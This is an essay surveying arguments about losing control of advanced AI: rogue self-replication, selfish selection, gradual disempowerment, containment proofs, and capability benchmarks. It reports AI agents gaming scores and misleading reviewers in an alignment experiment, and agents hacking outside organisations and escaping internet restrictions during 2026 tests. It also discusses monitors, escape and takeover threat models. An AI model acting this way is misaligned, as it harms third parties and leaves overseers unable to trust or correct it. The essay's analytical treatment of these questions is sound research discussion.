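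The last step is self-improvement. Aguirre argues that greater ability makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and that an AI, unlike a person, can redesign its own mind. But the company that built the original would be improving its own systems too, with far more hardware. A fugitive copy on a few hundred rented chips would probably fall behind, unless most progress came from ideas that need little computing to test. If it did fall behind, it would be a serious criminal nuisance, but not the most capable AI in the world, which a successor species would have to be.

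### Cane toads and computer chips

Aguirre compares a released general AI to the cane toad, the zebra mussel and the kudzu vine. People carried these species, deliberately or accidentally, to places with few defences against them, where they became extremely hard to eradicate. He thinks a system that could acquire resources, protect itself and multiply would spread just as easily in the digital world. The comparison helps explain why releasing an AI might be irreversible, and why it could do great harm without malice, as the cane toad did to Australia's wildlife.

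But unlike toads, which can multiply on insects and pond water, copies of a large AI model need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and companies already compete for both. Suppose a copy earns $12 an hour and its hardware rents for $10. It can save $2 an hour towards running another copy. But legitimate companies can run the same model and earn the same $12, so they will bid up the rent until hardly any profit remains. Rogue copies would then have to grow mainly through fraud, theft or illegal work, which investigators could look for. This objection would be much weaker if general AI could one day run on an ordinary laptop, because the copies could then spread through millions of poorly defended machines.

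Defenders would also have AI, whereas native frogs could not study the toad. Aguirre replies that "good" AI might contain the bad, but only if people delegated huge authority to it, which would itself mean losing control. That conclusion seems hasty, since banks already let software block suspicious payments without giving it control of the bank. His argument is stronger if attacks happen too fast for people to review the defending AI's decisions, because people would then have to trust it with whatever powers it needed.

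Rival AI systems might also hold one another back. Copies working for different owners would compete for the same computers and customers, and some might report the others to the police. Aguirre expects copies to cooperate, which is plausible if they share goals. But even if they competed, people would not necessarily benefit, just as a tenant farmer may lose his home whichever of two rival developers gets the land.

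Aguirre's view that succession is "virtually inevitable" after a wide release goes beyond the evidence. It would be much easier to believe if general AI needed little hardware, defenders had no better systems, and the released copies worked together.

### Would natural selection favour selfish machines?

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition could produce dangerous AI even if most developers tried to build safe systems. His 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more successfully than others, and offspring inherit the traits that helped their parents succeed. AI can meet these conditions without DNA because models vary, companies keep the ones that perform well, and later models copy their features.

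Hendrycks imagines two companies that use AI agents to run parts of their business. One tells its agent "don't break the law", and the other tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has, and a few more. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it. Over many generations, which may take minutes for software, the most successful agents would be those that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off.

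*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI that helps engineers design a cleverer but less understandable successor is selfish, even if the engineers asked it to.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?*, although they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Friederich is much more worried, according to Boudry in *The Selfish Machine*. In their reply, they accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only a minimum. In the clearest cases of natural selection, small random changes accumulate, individuals inherit traits only from their parents, and nobody plans the result. AI engineers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival companies.

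Boudry and Friederich think the breeding of domestic animals is a better model. Breeders also let only some animals reproduce, but they can select for docility and obedience. Companies would likewise choose AI that does what they want, so even ruthless competition wouldn't necessarily produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, though, that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

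The reply shows that competition doesn't automatically produce selfishness, but domestication is less comforting than it sounds. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, because some owners wanted them. Similarly, a company may want an agent that is loyal to it and merciless to everyone else. Buyers can also select only for traits they can observe, and an agent that breaks the law without getting caught looks just like an honest one with better results. The dispute continued after the reply appeared. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry reports that three biologists and AI scholars warned of "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and that the journal then published his objections and their answer.

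Boudry and Friederich left aside another reason to expect selfish machines, instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek them without any evolutionary pressure. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that this idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

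### Losing influence without a rebellion

Aguirre thinks people could lose their say without machines seizing power. As AI advice improves, he expects company directors and military commanders to defer to it more and more, because their rivals do, until they only click "yes, go ahead". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a full theory of this kind of change, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI ever disobeyed an order.

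Kulveit and colleagues start their theory with two reasons why these systems serve people. People direct them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people. An army needs soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a religion needs believers. They think people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has seen what happens without it.

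#### The economy

Firms mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of the economy's output goes to workers. If AI replaces workers, much less of that money will reach them, and firms will have less reason to make what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to hand work and decisions to AI. A firm that insists on checking every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide. A firm can also copy a trained AI system wherever it has the hardware, while a surgeon takes many years to train. Labour laws and payroll taxes raise the cost of employing people but not of using software. People may also choose not to learn skills they expect to be automated. A student who believes that machines will soon translate better than she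 ever could has little reason to learn Chinese, which leaves more of the work to machines.

The result could be what they call relative disempowerment, in which people would remain comfortable, and perhaps become richer, but would decide less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get the basics because AI-driven businesses had outbid them for land and energy. Some of the wage models also allow this possibility.

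The difficult step in this argument is from workers becoming poor to humans losing power. If machines earn the money, it goes to their owners, who are people. An economy run for a thousand billionaires would be very unequal, but it would still serve human wishes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too quickly, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. The speed doesn't seem decisive, since shareholders already own companies whose daily business they don't understand. They keep some control because they can replace the management. The owners of AI firms would lose control only if they could no longer do that, or if every possible replacement behaved the same way.

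#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as things that spread from person to person and compete for attention. Some, such as recipes, spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But all have depended on people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. This set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

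AI could remove that limit by writing, recommending and even consuming culture. An ideology hostile to people might then survive without human followers. AI could also test millions of variations of a message to find the most addictive one. Societies slowly learned to resist spam, but they would have less time to learn to resist these messages. Affectionate AI companions that never lose patience would attract many people without deceiving them.

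Their main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models to adopt a similar character. This is a real case of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily, but the harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent it. If anything, the case suggests that people can still correct such patterns when they notice them.

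Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people may not notice they are losing their say over the future. A worker knows when she has lost her job, but culture shapes what people want, so someone whose values had changed under the influence of AI might feel no loss. Sahoo concludes that elections and boycotts can't be relied on to fix the problem, and that society needs rules before such systems come into use. The argument is hard to test, because contentment could be a symptom of the problem. It also applies to television, advertising and parents, since they too shape what people want. Distinguishing harmful influence from ordinary cultural change would require evidence that doesn't depend on how people feel. Sahoo proposes an index that includes the share of widely consumed works made by humans and how much of people's social life involves other humans.

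#### The state

Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for taxes, labour and military service. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has to give them something to fight for. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated citizens and the rule of law helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

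AI would reduce this dependence in several ways. Governments would get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human ones sometimes do, and better surveillance could help governments stop protests before they began. AI might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens could not understand them without AI help. Governments would have good reasons to accept these changes, since rival countries would be making them and public services might improve.

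The argument about soldiers is perhaps the most convincing part of the theory, because it requires only machines that follow orders. The argument about taxes is weaker. Many governments spend heavily on people with severe disabilities without expecting taxes or military service from them, so law, habit and compassion clearly also influence what governments do. But the voters who support that spending are mostly people the state needs, and nobody knows how long these protections would last if the state no longer needed those voters.

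#### How each loss makes the others worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state might not correct a failing economy, because influence between the two can work in either direction. Governments regulate companies, but companies also lobby governments. Tobacco firms, for example, spent decades using their money to shape law and public opinion. A company that profits from replacing workers would have the means and motive to oppose laws that protect them.

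Attempts to fix one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, and officials can threaten to cut them off. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect culture, it gains power over what voters hear. If voters receive more direct power to keep the government in check, policy becomes more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions.

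These examples show that no single remedy is safe, but not that all remedies fail together. Twentieth-century welfare states gave governments great power over people's incomes, and many remained democratic. Kulveit and colleagues would say that those governments still needed workers. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe intervention is still possible.

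### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI's effect on governments with that of oil. A government that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, which political scientists call a "rentier state", has little need to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal, and it gains little from educating people whose work it doesn't need. The fear, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), is that AI would likewise become the dominant factor of production and reduce the incentive to invest in people.

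Oil states let us see how rulers behave when they don't depend on their people's work, and not all of them behave badly. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. This suggests that countries with good institutions might remain democratic through an AI boom, and that it would be wise to strengthen those institutions beforehand.

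In some respects, AI could weaken people's say over their government more than oil wealth does. Even the richest oil state needs people to work as police, so it has to keep some of its population loyal. A state with capable machines might not have to. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but its example is less reassuring for AI because its government still needs teachers, soldiers and civil servants.

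In other respects, the comparison may be too gloomy. Governments usually control the oil in their territory, whereas private companies own most advanced AI, and ordinary people can buy shares in some of those companies through their pension funds. An oil state can also sell to foreigners who have jobs, but if AI put people out of work everywhere, AI firms would have fewer customers with money. That would give them some reason to support people's incomes, though not a very strong one, because they could also sell to governments, wealthy owners and one another.

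### Votes, property and AI advisers

The most obvious objection to gradual disempowerment is that people could vote for governments that share out the gains from AI, long before people became unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue while having less and less effect on what governments do. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. With obedient machines, a leader could also ignore an election result without the cooperation of the thousands of officials and police officers needed today.

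*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a different threat to the vote. In one scenario, people befriend robots, campaign for their rights and eventually give them legal status. Robots soon outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most people starve, although nobody intended to kill them. The scenario has robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030, which seems far too early. It also depends on voters choosing to make themselves a minority, which would be strange and which they could refuse to do. The scenario is therefore more useful as a warning about robot suffrage than as a forecast.

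A second objection is that people without wages could live on property, such as shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues respond with an example from Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages, but lost power to entrepreneurs anyway. In a fast-growing economy, owners can become richer and still lose influence. If a family spends most of its investment returns, its wealth might grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 18%, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. After 20 years, the family would be more than two and a half times as rich, but its share of the economy would have fallen by about 90%.

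Many people would happily accept that. The aristocrats did not starve, and some of their descendants still live in the same houses. Property therefore seems to protect its owners reasonably well from poverty, as long as the courts uphold it, but poorly from losing influence.

AI could also help people defend themselves. If companies and ministries use AI to negotiate and plan, every citizen could have an AI adviser that reads new laws, compares political parties and argues on their behalf. A cheap adviser as good as the best human lawyer would help most people more than any reform of the legal profession. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their suggestions for strengthening human influence.

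However, the AI adviser would have to be loyal to its user rather than to the company that supplied it, and it would have to keep up with the systems on the other side. It would also make the user more dependent on AI. If he can't follow the arguments, he can judge his adviser only by its results or by asking another AI. An adviser can also help him only if someone has to listen to it, just as a lawyer is of little use against a ruler who ignores the courts.

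All three replies assume that people would want to resist. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they would, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises theories of gradual decline for leaving this out. The feedback in these theories almost always makes matters worse, but real societies also respond to technology with strikes, protest movements and new laws. People may also act on what they expect AI to do before it happens. A bank can collapse because its customers believe it will, even if its finances are sound. In the same way, fear of general AI could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before general AI exists.

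Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to lose power gradually without putting up serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might notice and coordinate, but they say far more about the pressures against resistance than about how it might succeed. Yet conflict could also end badly. A frightened government might automate its police sooner, or a country might race ahead because it feared its rivals. Jedlička's criticism makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't show that people would win. Their chances would probably be best while companies still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers, because strikes and mutinies could still work.

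## Can systems more capable than people be kept under control?

The owners of a general AI could keep control of it, much as shareholders control a company, if they could always retrain it, overrule it or switch it off. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that nobody could do this for long with a superintelligence, which would take power from its builders instead of giving them more.

### Why power might pass to the machine

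Aguirre counts a system as under meaningful human control if people can do five things:

- understand what it is doing and why
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour that hold
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

This list leaves out alignment because people might be unable to stop even an aligned system. Similarly, devoted parents want what is good for their small child, but he can't dismiss them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when it proposed a ceiling on superintelligence, warned that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

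Aguirre argues that control is adversarial by nature, because people need it when a system would otherwise do something they don't want, and that gives the system a reason to get around them. If the system is faster than they are and better at strategy, he thinks it will overcome whatever constraints they began with.

That last step is too strong, because starting positions matter a great deal in any contest. Prisons can hold people who are much cleverer than their guards because the guards have the keys and the walls, and the prisoner has almost nothing. But a prisoner who also kept the prison's accounts, wrote its security software and advised its governor would be harder to hold. Whether people can control a more capable system therefore depends largely on how much they come to rely on it.

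The next part of the argument applies even if the machine isn't hostile. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. A year at the company feels to her like about a week, and more than two weeks pass at the office during what feels like eight hours' sleep. Jack Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that her staff mean well but can't wait for her, so they find ways to work around her. They might condense two weeks of decisions into a page, offer her two options they have already chosen, and act on their own whenever she is away. She no longer runs the company, even though she still signs everything and nobody has rebelled.

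A difference in understanding would make this worse. Given enough time, the executive could understand every file, because her staff think roughly as she does. People supervising a superintelligence might be unable to follow its reasons however much time they had, so they would have to rely on its own summaries.

Being slower than an AI does not by itself prevent people from vetoing its actions. Courts are far slower than companies, but they can still stop a merger. A board could make an AI wait for approval before building a factory, however quickly the AI had drawn up the plans. But Aguirre expects anyone who insists on waiting to lose out to competitors, which is why he thinks military commanders will defer to AI.

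A discussion on the site Understanding AI includes the opposite forecast, that AI will make tactical decisions, as Waymo's driverless cars already do from second to second, while generals keep the strategic ones, such as what kinds of target to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit on how intelligent AI can become. The division of labour does seem stable only while people's strategic judgement is useful. If an army that let AI choose its targets kept winning, its enemies would find it hard not to do the same.

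Aguirre concludes that AI gives people power while it is a tool, but takes power from them as it becomes more autonomous. An autonomous agent takes over the decisions that a tool leaves to its user, along with the information and systems the user would need to take them back. The first developer of a superintelligence would therefore not control it for long, and would only have determined who released it. If he is right, racing to build it makes no sense even for a selfish company or government, and a small group of owners could not rule through obedient machines, because the machines would not stay obedient.

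Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and thinks such arguments are getting harder to rebut, because several problems that Aguirre and others warned about for years have since appeared in real products. That is a good reason to take their next predictions seriously. But people noticed those earlier problems and could work on them, while Aguirre is now predicting problems that nobody will be able to correct. Aguirre thinks people might be able to control a superintelligence if developers used formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and expanded its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He says this would require almost completely reversing current practice.

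### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) claim to have proved that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence. They base their proof on the halting problem. In 1936, Turing showed that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

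Alfonseca and colleagues show that no checker can always correctly determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. They suppose that such a checker exists, then construct a program that runs another program, T, in isolation, so that T itself can't hurt anyone. If T stops, the constructed program does something that harms people. It is therefore harmful if and only if T stops, so anyone could find out whether T stops by asking the checker about the constructed program. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

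For example, T could search through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. If the program's second step were to wipe a hospital's records, a perfect checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to tell whether it was safe to run the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that always did this correctly would need the perfect checker.

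The proof about the checker is sound, but it rules out something much more ambitious than engineers need. A more modest checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block some harmless, useful programs too, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as its definition of harm was right.

The proof also doesn't rule out verifying particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

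Alfonseca and colleagues' own example supports this reply. They compare containment with the search for "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. Their 2016 preprint mentioned about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case, although no general method exists for deciding whether a program will stop.

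Developers can also restrict what they build. CSER points out that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends designs that always halt. Developers can in principle run such a program in isolation on a given input and see what it does. This makes questions about its safety answerable, but the program may still be unsafe, and finding out could take impossibly long.

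Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions are useless for superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs powerful sensors and general programming languages. But people are general in the same sense, since anyone with pencil and paper could work through the steps of any program. As CSER observes, that hardly makes us unpredictable in principle. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI can't be contained, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

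In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. By that standard, people don't control horses or armies either. Aguirre's five conditions are a better test because they don't require people to predict everything.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. Even a small error rate matters if a system makes many decisions. At a million decisions a day, a checker that is wrong once in a million will make about one mistake a day. Whether that error rate is tolerable depends on whether anyone can undo the damage.

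Developers face more immediate obstacles than computability. Nobody can define "harm to humans" precisely enough for a program to check it. Engineers also train large models rather than writing them line by line, and nobody fully understands the enormous collection of numbers that results. Developers therefore depend on training, testing and monitoring their models.

### Can developers make the risk very small?

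Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks these methods can work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also expects well-built AI to help defend people against AI that others build carelessly. The risks would never reach zero, he writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

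Aguirre could agree that the risk depends on people's choices, since people could choose not to build a superintelligence. He and Amodei disagree about whether any way of building one would be safe. The exact size of a "very small" risk also matters, because developers keep producing new models. If each generation carried an independent 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, ten generations would carry a chance of almost 10%.

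*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for Amodei's view. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success).

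Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring. The agents shared their results, so they could build on one another's work. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions. A method counted only if it did not make the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

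For all ten faults, the best method improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements held up in models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all of the simulated conversations used as a further check. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising a method. On the seven faults they worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

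The corrections were partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to superintelligence, because the model doing the correcting was the weaker one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65% in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. So a model can help to correct a slightly more capable one. But the gap between a person and a superintelligence would be much larger, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

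The method also works only on faults that someone has already found and can measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the agents would have nothing to work on if a fault was new or too rare to have a test. Other faults might appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and could leave alignment lagging behind capability. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

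The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer of its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, where one described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Not all agents that cheat will be so open about it. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, so the rate could fall if agents hid their reasoning better, even if they cheated just as often.

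Monitorability, or how well people can see what a model is doing and understand why, is therefore very important to Amodei's case. But it seems to be declining. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI said in November 2026 that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Earlier that month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of how well developers can monitor their models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If the trend continues, models may earn better alignment scores while developers have less reason to trust them.

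Developers still mostly judge for themselves whether their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how much room for interpretation this leaves. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may well be true, but the company set the threshold, decided whether the model had crossed it, and had a commercial interest in the answer.

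Ratings by different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In July 2026, independent experts graded nine companies across six areas for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. But the institute, which Aguirre runs, campaigns on the risks of AI, so the companies may not accept it as neutral. Amodei himself wants legislation to require audits and independent evaluators inside the companies.

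### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites the incident in a passage about risks that don't start with malicious people.

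The time OpenAI took to notice may be the most worrying detail, because the power to shut a system down is of little use to people who don't know it is misbehaving. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had misconfigured the tests. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

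OpenAI's problems continued after the July attack. In September, the Associated Press reported that the company's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI then paused much of the work on its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

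Part of this record reflects poor security. A misconfigured test is a human mistake with well-understood remedies, such as checking the configuration and watching the network for unexpected traffic. A breach caused by such a mistake doesn't show that containment can't work.

Poor security explains how the agents could reach other organisations, but not why they attacked them. A trustworthy agent would not attack just because it could, so the attacks are evidence about alignment, as is the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stronger barriers would reduce the harm from models like these without making them more trustworthy.

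The record is mixed on Aguirre's five conditions. Limits on behaviour failed repeatedly, and people were late to understand what the agents were doing. But people could still override and shut down the systems. OpenAI contained its agents in July, stopped the affected training run in September and kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers can also change a model's goals to some extent, at least where they know what is wrong with it.

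The incidents show that developers do not reliably control the models they already have. They don't show that control is impossible, because people eventually found out what had happened and were able to act. That is only partly reassuring, since nobody knows how many incidents went undiscovered, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at hiding its actions than these agents were.

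The two sides also differ on how much proof developers should provide. *Keep the Future Human* opposes building highly intelligent, general and autonomous systems until people can guarantee that they are secure. Altman proposed a less demanding test to the United Nations Security Council in September, saying that developers should train a system only if they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Even that test will be hard to meet for a far more capable system while companies struggle to keep today's agents contained during tests.

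## How strong are the doubts that general AI is near?

Aguirre's first premise is that developers can build general AI soon. If they could not build it for decades, nobody would need to control it soon. Many researchers reject the premise. Some think present methods will never produce general intelligence, or that tests exaggerate what AI can do. Others expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, or doubt that AI does much to speed up its own development. Test scores have risen so quickly since 2025 that a few well-known versions of these doubts are out of date.

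### What the tests have measured

METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time an expert needs for a task is a good guide to whether a model will succeed at it.

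METR puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By February 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and that the human times for the longest tasks were often guesses. In May, METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

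*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of METR's tests on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

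Scores on other tests have moved in the same direction. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also runs FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The table also gives scores on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of game-like environments.

| Measure | Earlier result | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
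| METR time horizon, 50% success | 3.5 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | About a working week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% |

Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so Astra was not tested on quite the same problems as the models it is compared with. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 99.9% in the other set-up isn't comparable with earlier models' scores.

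Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has an even scale. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 10% to 20% on a test is a bigger improvement than going from 80% to 90%. The scores are good evidence that Astra is better than GPT-5, but much weaker evidence of how much better it is or how far it is from general AI.

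### Can present methods get there?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years that language is the wrong starting point for general AI, because text leaves out most of what people learn by living in the world. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes an essay in which he and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, even if trained "until the heat death of the universe". Marcus thinks developers will have to return to symbolic reasoning, in which programs manipulate explicit rules.

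Many specialists had the same doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of the 475 AI researchers it surveyed thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Its report described current AI's weaknesses in long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning, learning after training and dealing with the physical world. Brookings also cited an experiment by Apple researchers, who found that models built to reason step by step failed completely on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs.

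Brookings concluded in July 2025 that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Later results count against this view. The best ECI score rose by 17 points in the next 14 months, and OpenAI's agents now complete almost half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

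Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the view that these models only rearrange what people have written. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of successful independent checks within a week. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not yet accepted it. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, the proof is not evidence that Claude could have found it alone.

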